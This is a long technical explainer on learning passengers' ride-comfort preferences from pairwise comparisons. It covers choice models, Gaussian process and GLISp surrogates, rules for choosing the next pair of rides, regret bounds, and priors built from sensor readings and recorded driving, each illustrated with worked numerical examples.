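Suppose a passenger compares ride A with ride B 10 times and prefers A 8 times, then compares B with C 10 times and prefers B 7 times. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two rides' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that one is preferred to the other. The odds for A over B are 8 to 2, so the best estimate of their gap is ln 4, or 1.39. The odds for B over C are 7 to 3, so the estimated gap is ln(7/3), or 0.85. The gap between A and C is the sum, 2.23, which corresponds to odds of 4 × 7/3 = 28/3 for A over C. The passenger should prefer A to C in 28 of 31 comparisons, or about 90%, although he has never compared them.

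Thurstone's model predicts 91% from the same answers. With so few trials, the uncertainty is far larger than the difference between the models. A rough 95% interval for the Bradley–Terry prediction runs from 54% to 99%. The prediction can also be tested by asking the passenger to compare A and C. If he preferred C most of the time, no single score could account for his answers, and real judges are sometimes inconsistent in this way.

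The models' predictions differ more for rare answers. Suppose A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that C will beat A about once in 9,800 comparisons, while Thurstone's model predicts about once in 600,000. One mistake by a tired judge will therefore distort a Thurstone fit more than a Bradley–Terry fit.

In practice the engineer normally asks for each comparison once, not ten times. If A wins its only comparison with B, the best estimate of the gap between their scores is infinite, because a larger gap always makes that answer more probable. She also needs scores for settings that no one has tried. A surrogate deals with both problems by assuming something about how the score depends on the ride or on the settings.

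### Weighting a list of features

The simplest surrogate is a weighted sum of measurable features of a ride. Engineers choose the features, and the algorithm learns how much each one matters to the judge. Sadigh and colleagues learn scores for simulated driving this way.

A passenger's choice between the two rides in the weighted-sum example narrows the range of possible weights. Ride A had an acceleration term of 4 and a jerk term of 10, and ride B had 8 and 2. The weight on acceleration is fixed at 1, and the weight on jerk is w. If the passenger prefers A, then 4 + 10w is less than 8 + 2w, so w is below 0.5. He then compares ride C, with terms of 3 and 9, and ride D, with 5 and 1. If he prefers D, then w is above 0.25. Two answers have placed his weight between 0.25 and 0.5 without showing him any numbers. With more features, each answer rules out the weights on one side of a plane through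 the space of possible weights.

A third answer might imply that w is above 0.6, and then no weight would fit all three answers. To prevent this, the algorithm uses the choice model to multiply each weight's plausibility by the probability of the answer under that weight, rather than discarding weights. In the Bradley–Terry model, a passenger with w = 0.3 would prefer A to B with probability 0.83, and one with w = 0.8 would do so with probability 0.08. A preference for A therefore multiplies the plausibility of 0.3 relative to 0.8 by about ten, but it does not rule out 0.8, which later answers can make more plausible again. A contradictory answer spreads the plausibility over more weights. Sadigh and colleagues keep such a distribution over weights, and theirs is log-concave, so it has a single peak. The two-answer model does not allow ties, so a judge who feels no difference has to guess,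 or the engineer has to drop the comparison.

A weighted sum needs few comparisons because it has few unknowns, but it can only express preferences about features on the list. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) uses seven features to learn driving preferences:

- distance from the centre of the lane
- distance from the edge of the road
- alignment with the road
- distance to other cars
- speed
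- being in the right-hand lane
- driving in reverse.

None of them measures acceleration, braking or jerk. If a passenger dislikes hard braking, the algorithm can only attribute his answers to something else, such as speed.

*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem by adding a feature computed by a small neural network, which the algorithm trains on the same comparisons, so nobody has to write the feature by hand. In a driving scenario from earlier work, the extra feature improved predictions of users' choices. The drawback is that someone then has to work out what the network has learned, and the team did a separate analysis for this.

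### A Gaussian process

An engineer can also drop the list of features and learn a score directly from the settings. She then needs some other assumption to infer anything about a third ride from a comparison between two. Biyik, Huynh and colleagues, in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, note that some methods that learn from demonstrations assume a linear score, while others assume less structure but need a very large amount of data. A Gaussian process is a compromise that assumes only that similar settings have similar scores.

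Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, gave the standard version. Their method has four steps.

1. *State how similar the scores should be.* Before any answers, the scores of all the rides have a joint normal distribution with mean zero. The correlation between two rides depends on the distance r between their settings, typically as exp(−r²/2ℓ²). The length ℓ is how far one has to move a setting before the score changes much. Two rides half of ℓ apart have a correlation of 0.88. At three times ℓ it is about 0.01, so a comparison involving one says almost nothing about the other.
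2. *Add the answers.* Each comparison has a probability given by Thurstone's formula.
3. *Find the most probable scores.* The algorithm minimises a sum of two penalties, one for scores that make the answers improbable and one for scores that vary too sharply between neighbouring settings. The problem is convex, so it has no false minimum to get stuck in. The second penalty also removes the infinite gap.
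4. *Estimate the uncertainty.* The algorithm can then give a probability for any new comparison. Where it has little data the probability stays near 50%.

The algorithm can also estimate ℓ and the judge's noise level σ by finding the values that make the whole set of answers most probable.

Benavoli illustrates the method with room temperature. An imaginary resident has three favourite temperatures, for exercise, work and rest, and a formula generates her answers. After 19 comparisons among temperatures from 10 to 25 °C, the fitted model did not show whether she preferred 20 °C to 18 °C, because no comparison had involved 18 °C. After 40 comparisons, it gave a probability close to 1 that she preferred 20 °C, even though she had still not compared the two directly. This result comes from her other comparisons and depends on the assumption that her preferences change smoothly with temperature.

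If a judge prefers A to B and later B to A, Chu and Ghahramani's model treats the conflict as noise. The two answers together are most probable when A and B have equal scores, so the conflict moves the estimated scores closer together. Without the noise term, no scores could satisfy both answers.

Their model does not allow ties. A smooth distribution over scores gives two rides exactly equal scores with probability zero, so, as Benavoli points out, a model that treated a tie as exact equality would give any reported tie a probability of zero. He instead uses the *just noticeable difference*, an idea Duncan Luce proposed in 1956, under which a judge reports a preference only if the gap between the scores exceeds a threshold δ. Ties are then no longer transitive. With a threshold of 1 and scores of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, the judge cannot tell the first ride from the second or the second from the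 third, but can tell the first from the third.

Dewancker and colleagues use an extension of Bradley–Terry by Rao and Kupper instead, which has a tie parameter β:

P(A preferred) = e^(u_A) / (e^(u_A) + β·e^(u_B)).

The formula for B swaps the two scores, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. If β is 1, ties never happen. β is higher for a judge who finds rides hard to tell apart. If β is 2 and the rides have equal scores, the three answers are equally likely. If β is 2 and A scores ln 4 higher than B, the passenger prefers A with probability 6/9, prefers B with probability 1/9, and calls it a tie with probability 2/9.

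### Why the posterior is not Gaussian

The name "Gaussian process" describes the scores before the judge answers. Bayes' rule multiplies that starting distribution by the probability of the answers given the scores, and the product, called the *posterior*, describes the scores afterwards. Comparisons make the posterior lopsided, whereas a sensor that measured comfort with normally distributed errors would leave it a bell curve. An answer from a perfectly reliable judge removes the part of the bell curve in which the other ride was better, and a noisy judge's answer makes that cut gradual. Benavoli calls this lopsided posterior a skew Gaussian process.

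Chu and Ghahramani approximate the posterior with *Laplace's method*, which finds its peak and fits a bell curve with the same curvature there. This can be quite inaccurate, as an example with a single comparison shows. Suppose that before the answer the gap between A and B has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the judge is fairly reliable, with comparison noise (the √2·σ of Thurstone's formula) of 0.1. If the judge prefers A, the exact posterior has an average gap of 0.79 and leaves a 3% chance that B is really the better ride. Laplace's method gives 0.24 and 27%. The exact posterior is lopsided and its peak is close to zero, so a symmetrical bell curve centred there puts too much probability below zero. With noise of 1 instead of 0.1, the exact chance is 25% and Laplace's method still gives 27%, so in this example the approximation is less accurate for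 the more reliable judge.

Other methods get closer at the price of more computation:

- *Expectation propagation* matches the overall average and spread of the posterior rather than its peak. Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, checked it and Laplace's method against long sampling runs on the related problem of yes/no classification, and found that it had the advantage.
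- *Variational inference*, which Dewancker and colleagues use, searches a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the posterior. Their family treats the rides' scores as independent of each other, so it loses the correlations between them.
- *Markov chain Monte Carlo* draws many samples from the posterior itself. Benavoli used 60,000 for the room temperatures.

De Witte and colleagues say that Laplace's method approximates the true posterior poorly, but a poor approximation may still guide a search well enough. They simulated the block-pushing task with three repetitions, using a formula to supply the judgments. Most of the algorithms did about equally well, although they approximated the posterior in different ways.

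### GLISp's smooth function

GLISp has no starting distribution and, in its basic form, no choice model. It looks for a smooth function that agrees with the answers. Here lower scores are better again, as Zhu and colleagues have it. The surrogate is a sum of bumps, one centred on each combination of settings that the engineer has tried:

Ĵ(θ) = β₁·h(θ, θ₁) + β₂·h(θ, θ₂) + … + β_N·h(θ, θ_N).

Each h equals 1 at its own centre (for the usual choices) and falls towards 0 further away. The algorithm has to find the heights β, which can be negative. Every answer becomes a constraint on them:

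- if the judge prefers A to B, then Ĵ(A) ≤ Ĵ(B) − m + s;
- if he finds them equally good, then Ĵ(A) and Ĵ(B) differ by at most m + s.

The *margin* m is a small positive number. Without it, a completely flat surrogate would satisfy every constraint. The *slack* s, which has a separate value for each comparison and cannot be negative, is the amount by which the surrogate may violate that answer. The algorithm then minimises

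c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + c_M·s_M + (λ/2)·(β₁² + … + β_N²).

The c's set how much it matters to satisfy each answer, and λ sets the penalty for tall bumps. This is a quadratic programme, a standard type of problem with a single solution that computers find quickly.

Suppose an engineer is tuning one damper setting, scaled from −1 to 1. The engineer has tried A at 0 and B at 1, and the passenger prefers A. Let h be 1/(1 + r⁴), where r is the distance from the centre, so each bump has height 0.5 at the other ride. With the margin set to 1 and a small λ, the solution is β = −1 for A and +1 for B. The surrogate then scores A at −0.5 and B at +0.5, a difference equal to the margin. It also scores settings that nobody has tried. At −0.5, on the far side of A from B, the score is −0.78, which is lower and therefore better than A's, so a single answer already suggests which direction to try next.

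Contradictory answers require slack. Suppose the passenger prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. When the three constraints are added together, the scores cancel, leaving a total slack of at least 3m. If the answers carry equal weight, the solution with the lowest penalty is a flat surrogate, which ranks none of the three rides above another and has a slack of m on each constraint. According to *GLISp-r* (2022), however, GLISp puts more weight on comparisons that involve the best ride so far, so it is more likely to violate an answer about two inferior rides. Cercola and colleagues square the slacks, which penalizes one large violation more than several small ones with the same total. Zhu and colleagues point out that even perfectly consistent answers may require slack, because the bumps may be too inflexible to reproduce them.

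The surrogate can guide the search without looking much like the judge's real score. Bemporad and Piga tested GLISp on a mathematical function of two variables, using the function's values to decide each comparison. Over 25 trials the surrogate guided the search towards the minimum, but its shape was quite different from the true function's. They warn that it may be useless for predicting a comparison between two settings far from any that the judge has seen. The surrogate has no measure of uncertainty, so GLISp uses distance from the settings already tried as a guide to where information is scarcest. However, Bemporad and Piga also derive probabilities from the same fit, as an optional way of choosing the next trial.

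### What comparisons cannot reveal

All of these surrogates produce numbers, and it is tempting to read more into them than the answers contain.

The zero point is arbitrary because the choice models and GLISp's constraints use only differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. A score of 0 therefore doesn't mean the ride felt neutral, and a negative score doesn't necessarily mean it felt unpleasant.

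The unit is arbitrary too. A judge whose scores for three rides are 0, 1 and 3, with noise of 1, will give the same answers as a judge whose scores are 0, 2 and 6, with noise of 2. Benavoli fixes the scale of the score at 1 in his noise-free model because no set of answers could determine it. In GLISp, the margin sets the unit. Zhu and colleagues used a margin of one millionth, while Bemporad and Piga used 1 in their two-variable test. As long as the surrogate needs no slack, the larger margin only makes every score a million times larger.

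Without noise in the judgments, comparisons can't show even the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. A perfectly consistent judge gives the same answers whether his scores are 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 1,000. In the A/B/C example, the engineer could say that the gap between A and B was 1.6 times the gap between B and C only because the passenger sometimes changed his mind. That ratio also depends on the noise in his judgment being the same for every pair. If he finds jolts easy to tell apart and slow swaying hard, his answers about jolts will be more consistent, and the model will give jolts more weight, as if he cared more about them.

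Comparisons also cannot show whether the best ride is good enough, because fifty sickening rides could produce the same 49 answers as fifty pleasant ones. The engineer has to ask that question separately, as in *C-GLISp*.

Finally, comparisons do not show whether one person feels more strongly than another. Suppose one passenger prefers the gentle setting to the brisk one in 9 comparisons out of 10, while another prefers the brisk one in 6 out of 10. The Bradley–Terry gaps are 2.2 and 0.4, so adding the scores to choose one setting for both would favor the gentle one. But the first passenger may hardly mind either way and simply be good at noticing the difference, while the second may feel strongly but remember the previous ride poorly. Each gap measures the strength of a passenger's preference relative to the noise in that passenger's own answers, so adding the scores gives more weight to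 passengers who answer more consistently.

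## How the next pair of rides is chosen

A comparison usually takes two rides and yields at most one bit of information, so an engineer who picks pairs carelessly will run out of rides before she finds good settings.

Suppose a planner has five weights, each with ten possible values, which makes 100,000 combinations. Sixteen answers of "better" or "worse" can come out in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways, too few to single out one combination. Seventeen can come out in 131,072 ways, so the search needs at least 17 comparisons, even if the passenger never makes a mistake. That means 34 rides if both rides are new each time, or 18 if the passenger compares each new ride with the best so far. A passenger who answers wrongly one time in ten conveys only about half a bit per answer, which nearly doubles the minimum number of comparisons.

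If she assumes nothing about his preferences, 17 comparisons are far too few. Showing that one combination is the best of 100,000 unrelated ones takes 99,999 comparisons, because every other combination has to lose at least once and each comparison produces one loser. To get close to 17, she needs each answer to rule out many combinations at once, which is possible only if similar settings give similar rides.

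Suppose a weight has ten levels, and comfort rises to a single peak as the weight increases, then falls. If the passenger prefers level 5 to level 6, the peak cannot be at level 6 or above, so one answer rules out five levels. Repeating this finds the best level in at most four comparisons, instead of the nine needed without the assumption. Five weights that acted independently would take at most 20. A planner's weights interact, so this shortcut is not reliable in real searches.

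The engineer can also settle for less than the exact optimum. If the passenger would be equally happy with any of the 1,000 best combinations, the theoretical minimum falls from 17 comparisons to 7.

### The expected utility of the best option

One widely used acquisition function rates a pair of rides by how good the better one is likely to be. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, introduced it for people comparing the results of experiments, including hypothetical results. (A passenger can't feel a hypothetical ride.) Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, applied it to choosing settings directly. With higher scores better, the *expected utility of the best option* (EUBO) is

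EUBO(A, B) = E[ max(u_A, u_B) ],

where E is the average over the surrogate's uncertainty about the two scores.

Suppose the current best ride, A, scores 1.0 with certainty. Candidate B has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while candidate C has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Their errors are normal and independent. Despite its lower mean, C has a 31% chance of beating A, compared with 16% for B. When C beats A, it does so by nearly 0.4 on average, compared with about 0.05 for B. Multiplying the chance by the margin gives an expected gain of 0.119 from C and 0.008 from B. EUBO is therefore about 1.12 for A with C and 1.01 for A with B, so the engineer tries C.

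EUBO is the best possible rule if the passenger makes no errors and only one comparison remains. Whatever that comparison is, the engineer would recommend some ride P after one answer and some ride Q after the other. She would do at least as well by asking the passenger to compare P with Q, because he would then pick the better of the two. The average score of the ride he picks is the EUBO of that pair.

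When the passenger makes errors, choosing pairs by EUBO is no longer exactly optimal. Astudillo's team assume a Bradley–Terry passenger who picks the better ride 73% of the time when the two scores differ by λ. With this passenger, a pair chosen by EUBO gives an expected final score at most 0.28λ below what the best pair would give with an error-free passenger. If λ is 0.1, the loss is at most 0.03.

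Many searches instead use *expected improvement*, a rule borrowed from optimisation with numerical scores. It counts only how much the better ride of a pair exceeds the best estimate so far, which is 1.0 here.

| Pair | EUBO | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.01 | 0.008 |
| A and C | 1.12 | 0.119 |
| B and C | 1.06 | 0.125 |

Expected improvement chooses B and C, because A's score is already known and including it adds nothing. But the engineer learns about a new ride mainly by having the passenger compare it with a good one, and if he prefers C to B, he still has not said whether C is better than A. Leaving out A would be sensible if she were measuring scores, since measuring it again would waste a run. In tests where known functions supplied the answers, Astudillo and colleagues found that expected improvement and EUBO did about equally well early on, but expected improvement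 then tended to stall. EUBO did best on all but one of the problems in their main comparison.

EUBO chooses poorly when the surrogate is overconfident. If the surrogate wrongly gave C a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected gain from C would fall almost to zero, and the engineer would try B. Such overconfidence can arise if the Gaussian process assumes that scores change more slowly with the settings than they do. EUBO also treats every comparison as the last, so it doesn't count how much a ride would make later comparisons more useful.

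### Distance from the settings already tried

GLISp combines its surrogate with a bonus for distance from the settings already tried. With lower scores better again, the next settings θ are those that minimise

Ĵ(θ)/R − δ·z(θ), with z(θ) = arctan( 1 / (1/r₁² + 1/r₂² + … + 1/r_N²) ).

Ĵ is the surrogate, and R is the difference between its highest and lowest values at the settings already tried. Each r is the distance from θ to one of those settings. The bonus z is zero at those settings and grows with distance from them, but the arctangent keeps it bounded. The engineer chooses δ, the weight on exploration.

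In the earlier damper example, the passenger preferred A (at 0) to B (at 1) on a scale from −1 to 1. With δ = 0, the next trial is at the surrogate's minimum, about −0.48. With δ = 1, it is at about −0.9, where the surrogate's value is worse but no trial is nearby. With a very large δ, it is at −1 whether the passenger preferred A or B.

*C-GLISp* explains that a search with no exploration may settle on a local optimum, and that one with far too much exploration covers the whole range regardless of the judge's answers. Distance is also a crude substitute for uncertainty, because GLISp gives a bonus for trying distant rear damper settings even if the rear damper hardly affects the ride. Rescaling a setting also changes the bonus, even though the car is the same.

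*C-GLISp* also uses the judge's answers about whether each earlier run was feasible and satisfactory. The algorithm estimates the probability of a "yes" to each question at untried settings by averaging the earlier answers, with nearby trials counting most. It then adds a penalty for each question, equal to a weight times the probability of a "no". In the simulated driving test, the default weights were 1 for feasibility and 0.5 for satisfaction. A setting with a 20% chance of being feasible and a 40% chance of being satisfactory would get a penalty of 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, which is more than the surrogate's range over the settings already tried. Because early estimates can be poor, the algorithm lowers these weights when it predicts the existing answers badly.

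For the driving test, Zhu labelled a run infeasible if, for example, the car hit the other vehicle or weaved, or if the controller could not finish its calculations in time. In a satisfactory run, the car moved no more than 5 metres sideways when overtaking and did not weave in its lane. After 50 simulated runs, the chosen settings met both standards, but the controller only just finished in time, with its slowest calculation taking 0.079 of the 0.085 seconds available.

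The extra questions helped the search find feasible settings but made it less precise. On a test function with a small feasible region, *C-GLISp* ended with feasible settings in 96 of 100 runs, compared with 66 for GLISp and 33 for a Bayesian search using expected improvement. But GLISp came within 5% of the optimum in 28 runs and *C-GLISp* in none, because *C-GLISp* used more of its trials to explore. A program answered all the questions, and the benchmark did not include EUBO.

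### The most informative question

When the surrogate is a weighted sum of features, the engineer can choose the pair of rides whose comparison should reveal the most about the weights. Sadigh and colleagues used *volume removal*, which picks the pair expected to most reduce the total plausibility of the possible weights, whichever ride the person prefers.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports that volume removal sometimes fails to produce informative questions. For example, if the two rides are identical, the passenger has to guess, and either answer halves the plausibility of every possible weight. This removes as much plausibility as a perfect question would, but leaves the relative plausibility of the weights unchanged.

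The alternative is *information gain*:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | weights).

H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty in the algorithm's prediction of the answer. The second is the passenger's own uncertainty, averaged over the weights he might have. For two identical rides, both terms are 1, so the gain is zero.

The earlier example with acceleration and jerk illustrates the rule. Suppose the passenger's weight on jerk is either 0.3 or 0.8, with equal probability. He would prefer ride A to B with probability 0.83 if the weight is 0.3 and 0.08 if it is 0.8, so the gain is about 0.46 bits. For ride C over D, the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.01, and the gain is about 0.20 bits. The engineer should therefore ask about A and B. Comparing C and D provides less information partly because a passenger with a weight of 0.3 would find it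 hard to choose between them.

*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) mainly argues for avoiding such questions. It notes that difficult questions can frustrate people and that every question takes time and effort. The 2020 paper also includes a rule for when to stop asking.

Choosing pairs by information gain works poorly when the information is not what the engineer needs. A comparison between two terrible rides may reveal a lot about how the passenger trades acceleration against jerk, but little about which good ride he would choose. And if his answers depend on a feature missing from the list, more informative questions will narrow the algorithm's estimate around the wrong weights.

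### What a guarantee promises

Two of these approaches have proofs about *regret*, the gap between the chosen settings and the best ones. Astudillo's team prove that under EUBO the average regret after n questions eventually shrinks faster than 1/n. They also construct a case in which the average regret under expected improvement never falls below a fixed amount. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) say in *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization* that the EUBO proof covers only a finite set of options, and they offer a guarantee for continuous settings.

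Their algorithm, POP-BO, keeps every score function that explains the answers almost as well as the best-fitting one. It then picks the ride that could beat the previous ride by the most, judged by the most favourable of those functions. The guarantee is about *cumulative regret*, which adds up the shortfall of every ride during tuning. It requires that the settings lie in fixed ranges, that the score varies smoothly with a finite limit on its roughness, and that the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. For T comparisons, d settings and the bell-shaped correlation described earlier, the cumulative regret then grows, with high probability, no faster than a constant times

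T^(3/4) · (log T)^(3(d+1)/4).

Dividing by T gives the average regret per comparison, which approaches zero slowly. Even ignoring the logarithm, halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. According to Xu and colleagues, having preferences instead of numerical scores multiplies the cumulative bound by roughly T^(1/4).

With five settings, the bound on average regret is proportional to (log T)^4.5 / T^(1/4). Because of the logarithm, the bound keeps increasing until T reaches about 66 million. So the theorem proves that the search works eventually, but the engineer can't use it to predict what 50 comparisons will achieve. For that she has to rely on simulations, where POP-BO made good progress within a few dozen comparisons.

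One of those simulations concerned comfort, though in rooms rather than cars. POP-BO tuned air temperature and air speed for simulated occupants, whose scores came from the Predicted Mean Vote model, a standard formula for thermal sensation. The program turned the scores into answers using the same Bradley–Terry model that the guarantee assumes. Averaged over 30 runs, EUBO found slightly better final settings, but its cumulative regret was almost twice POP-BO's, so its occupants would have been considerably less comfortable during tuning. On a test function with six settings, however, EUBO had the lower cumulative regret.

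### Rides that cost more than answers

The methods described so far choose rides as if only the number of comparisons mattered. In *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, Erarslan, Päiväkumpu and colleagues (2025) account separately for the resources needed to produce an option and those needed to judge it. The best pattern of comparisons depends on the ratio between the two.

Suppose the budget is 210 units, producing a ride uses 10, and an answer uses 1. Comparing two new rides uses 21 units, so the engineer gets 10 answers. If we ignore the first few rides, comparing each new ride with the previous one uses 11 units and gives 19 answers, while comparing it with five earlier ones uses 15 and gives 70 answers from 14 new rides. Erarslan and colleagues ran three such versions of EUBO on a test function. Comparing each new option with five earlier ones did best when production was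 the main demand on the budget. Comparing with the previous option did best when production and judging used similar amounts, and fresh pairs did best when only judging used much of the budget.

A ride takes minutes and an answer takes seconds, so asking for many comparisons per ride is a more efficient use of time. This works well for a judge looking at saved plots on a screen, but a passenger has to remember the earlier rides. Erarslan and colleagues therefore concentrate on comparing each new option only with the previous one. This also suits products that deteriorate, as memories of a ride presumably do.

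Their rule picks the new option for which the judge's answer should reveal the most about the highest achievable score, rather than about the whole score function. The method also allows ties and learns the judge's just noticeable difference from the answers. In tests on seven functions, a program acted as the judge and rated 10% to 34% of random pairs as ties. After 30 rounds, the method had lower average regret on all seven functions than EUBO restricted to consecutive comparisons, and lower average regret than POP-BO on the four where the team could run POP-BO. The program followed the same three-answer model as the method, which gave the method an advantage. When the program could always tell the options apart, EUBO had the lowest regret.

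The team also tried the method on an extruder that makes plant-based meat substitutes. Each change of settings took 5 to 10 minutes to show in the product, and the operators had to judge each sample while it was still warm. Three operators each completed 30 rounds, using preset settings for the first 15. All three were satisfied with the final result, and none found anything better in one to four further attempts of their own. This is encouraging evidence that consecutive comparisons can work with real judges, but the trial did not include a rival method, so it does not show that this rule was better than another.

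### The passenger sits through the bad rides

Unlike a simulated passenger, a real one has to sit through the bad rides. In the EUBO example, C is likely to be worse than A. Its average score is 0.7, so a ride in C scores 0.3 less on average than another ride in A. If the passenger then keeps whichever he prefers, every later ride is better by 0.12 on average, which makes up for the loss by the third later ride. Trying B loses him only 0.1, but the expected gain is so small that it takes 12 later rides to make up for it. So the cautious choice can be worse for a passenger who will use the car for years. A paid tester who never rides in the finished car sits through the same trials without benefiting from the later improvement.

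EUBO also doesn't account for how bad the worse ride in a pair is, because it averages only the better ride's score. The passenger keeps A whether C scores 0.9 or scores −1 and makes him feel ill, so EUBO gives both outcomes the same value. An engineer who cares about the difference has to add something to the rule, such as *C-GLISp*'s penalties or a fixed limit on acceleration applied before the ride.

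She should also count both rides in each comparison, because the passenger has to experience both. Xu's team make the same point about occupants comparing room temperatures. Comparing a new ride with the best so far is easier on the passenger than comparing two new ones, because at least one ride is likely to be good.

*Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* likewise notes that a person may suffer while evaluating inferior settings. The researchers therefore examined every trajectory their simulated passenger compared, as well as the final recommendation. They found that starting from numerical data based on earlier driving reduced the number of inferior trajectories, a benefit that the final regret alone would not have shown.

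## How sensor data and driving records reduce the number of rides

Engineers already know that most people dislike very hard braking, but a search that learns only from comparisons has to test hard braking on a passenger to find this out. An engineer could instead start the search with a rough formula for comfort, or with records of how people drive, and use the passenger's answers to correct it. Statisticians call this starting information a *prior*.

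A prior doesn't need to be nearly as accurate as a formula that replaces the passenger's judgment, because the passenger can correct it if it ranks two good rides in the wrong order. The prior's main purpose is to keep the search away from settings that hardly anyone would like.

*Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski, 2026) reverses the roles of measurements and human judgments. Its goal is measurable, and an expert's comparisons only help the search reach it with fewer measurements. When comparisons are noisy or expensive, the method relies on measurements alone and does as well as an ordinary search. An engineer tuning for comfort can't do the same, because measurements alone would lead her to the settings the formula favours, whether or not the passenger likes them.

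### Sensor readings as a hypothesis about comfort

Cercola and colleagues add sensor readings to GLISp. An expert chooses some measurable quantities J₁ to Jₚ, and the algorithm combines them into a *hypothesis function*:

H(θ) = w₁·J₁(θ) + … + wₚ·Jₚ(θ).

The expert doesn't have to choose the weights. The algorithm finds them together with the heights β of the surrogate's bumps, by minimising

s₁² + … + s_M² + λ·(β₁² + … + β_N²) + μ·[ (Ĵ(θ₁) − H(θ₁))² + … + (Ĵ(θ_N) − H(θ_N))² ].

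The passenger's answers impose the same constraints as before. The new last term penalises differences between the surrogate Ĵ and the hypothesis at the settings already tried, and μ sets the size of the penalty. When μ = 0, the sensors have no influence. The problem is still a quadratic programme because H is a weighted sum.

Suppose the passenger prefers ride A to B and B to C, and the RMS vertical accelerations were 0.5, 0.6 and 1.4 m/s². With a margin of 1, a small λ and a much larger μ, the weight on acceleration is about 10, and the surrogate scores the rides at about 5, 6 and 14. Consistent comparisons show only the order of the rides, so the relative sizes of the gaps come from the readings. The surrogate now scores settings like C's as far worse than the others.

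The published formulation allows negative weights, so the algorithm can give a reading a negative weight if a passenger keeps preferring rides where that reading is higher. The algorithm could therefore fit the people in the Delft simulator who felt less discomfort when jerk was higher. But no choice of weights can make up for a quantity that the expert left out. If a quantity is missing, the penalty pulls the surrogate towards the wrong scores, and if μ is large, the algorithm may contradict some of the passenger's answers to reduce the penalty.

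The algorithm therefore uses *cross-validation* to decide how large μ should be. Suppose it has 20 comparisons. It divides them into five groups of four, fits the surrogate to four of the groups, and counts how many answers in the remaining group the surrogate gets wrong. It leaves out each group in turn and adds up the errors, which gives a total out of 20 for that value of μ. It does the same for other combinations of μ, λ and the width of the bumps, and keeps the one with the fewest errors. The search repeats this at intervals as answers come in. But with only five or six comparisons, one careless answer can decide the result, and the sensors should help most at this early stage.

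Cercola and colleagues tested the method on three problems, running each 10 times with a program that gave noise-free answers. The first was a mathematical function of seven variables, with new random coefficients in each run. After 8 iterations, the average error was about 0.45 with the hypothesis and 2.82 without it, and by the end it was 0.28 and 1.90. But the hypothesis had exactly the same form as the function that supplied the answers, so the new version had to learn only five coefficients, while plain GLISp had to learn about an unknown function of seven variables.

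The test with front and rear damping was favourable in the same way, because the hypothesis combined the same two readings as the program's formula, vertical acceleration and pitch rate. The new version came close to the best settings in about 7 iterations. Its final average error was about a tenth of plain GLISp's.

Only the remaining test used an incomplete hypothesis. The researchers added front and rear stiffness to the settings, so a tyre could lose contact with the road. The program penalised the time without grip, but the hypothesis left it out because sensors that detect this are expensive and uncommon. The new version still had a lower average error and varied less between runs, although the team reports this only as a graph. This result is more informative than the other two, but it is a mild test of a wrong hypothesis because the comfort terms were still correct. The program also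 detected every moment of lost grip, whereas a passenger might not feel a wheel go light for a tenth of a second. None of the tests used a hypothesis that favoured bad rides.

The team also suspects that its penalty is too strict when the hypothesis is incomplete, because it pushes the surrogate to match the hypothesis's actual scores. The team suggests matching only how the score changes with the readings.

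### A virtual judge made from driving records

Theiner and colleagues instead take their prior from human drivers. Their planner has five weights, and they had found that tuning more than three from preferences alone took an impractical number of rides.

A model fitted to the recorded laps describes how people typically drive each part of the track and how much their driving varies. A simulated lap scores well if it is probable under this model. Suppose the drivers averaged 60 km/h on a bend, with a standard deviation of 5 km/h, and 120 km/h on a straight, with a standard deviation of 15 km/h. If we consider each place separately, a simulated lap loses 4.5 points for going 15 km/h above the average on the bend (three standard deviations, squared and halved) but only 0.5 on the straight. It loses the same number of points for going 15 km/h below the average, so caution lowers the score as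 much as speed does.

A program that compares laps by this score is a *virtual judge*. The search uses it only to get started, and would do so even with a real passenger. A simulated passenger, by contrast, stands in for the person whose preferences the search is trying to learn.

The team used the virtual judge to score all 3,125 combinations on its grid of weights. They kept the 243 pairs with the largest differences in score, and the algorithm treated these as comparisons already made. Such pairs presumably compare reasonable rides with terrible ones, so they help the search avoid bad weights but don't identify the best ride. Theiner and colleagues warn against confining the search to the region the virtual judge scores highest.

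The drivers' data covered five driving styles. The team used four to build the virtual judge and the fifth to simulate the passenger. In the run the team describes in detail, the ordinary search needed about 60 comparisons, or 120 rides, to match the result that the search with the virtual judge reached on its first comparison. The virtual judge also helped consistently across five runs of each method. With the same number of rides, GLISp did about as well as the ordinary search.

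In *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, the same group gives the algorithm the virtual judge's scores rather than its comparisons. The search starts with 100 numerical evaluations that need no passenger. It uses the first 80 to explore the whole range of weights and the last 20 to look for the best ones. Engineers call such methods *multi-fidelity* because they combine rough information that is easy to get with accurate information that is hard to get.

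The paper tries two ways of combining them. The *autoregressive* model assumes

passenger's score = drivers' score + correction.

The 100 evaluations determine the drivers' score. The correction is a Gaussian process with a mean of zero before the passenger answers, and the algorithm learns it from his comparisons. If two rides have the same drivers' score but he prefers the gentler one, the correction rises for that ride and for others with similar weights. The algorithm therefore only has to learn from his comparisons how he differs from the recorded drivers.

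The other model, called *coregionalisation*, treats the two scores as separate functions and estimates how strongly they are correlated. It is more flexible because the estimated correlation can be close to zero if the records are nearly irrelevant. But a few comparisons provide little evidence for estimating a correlation, which the group thinks is why the model gave less consistent results.

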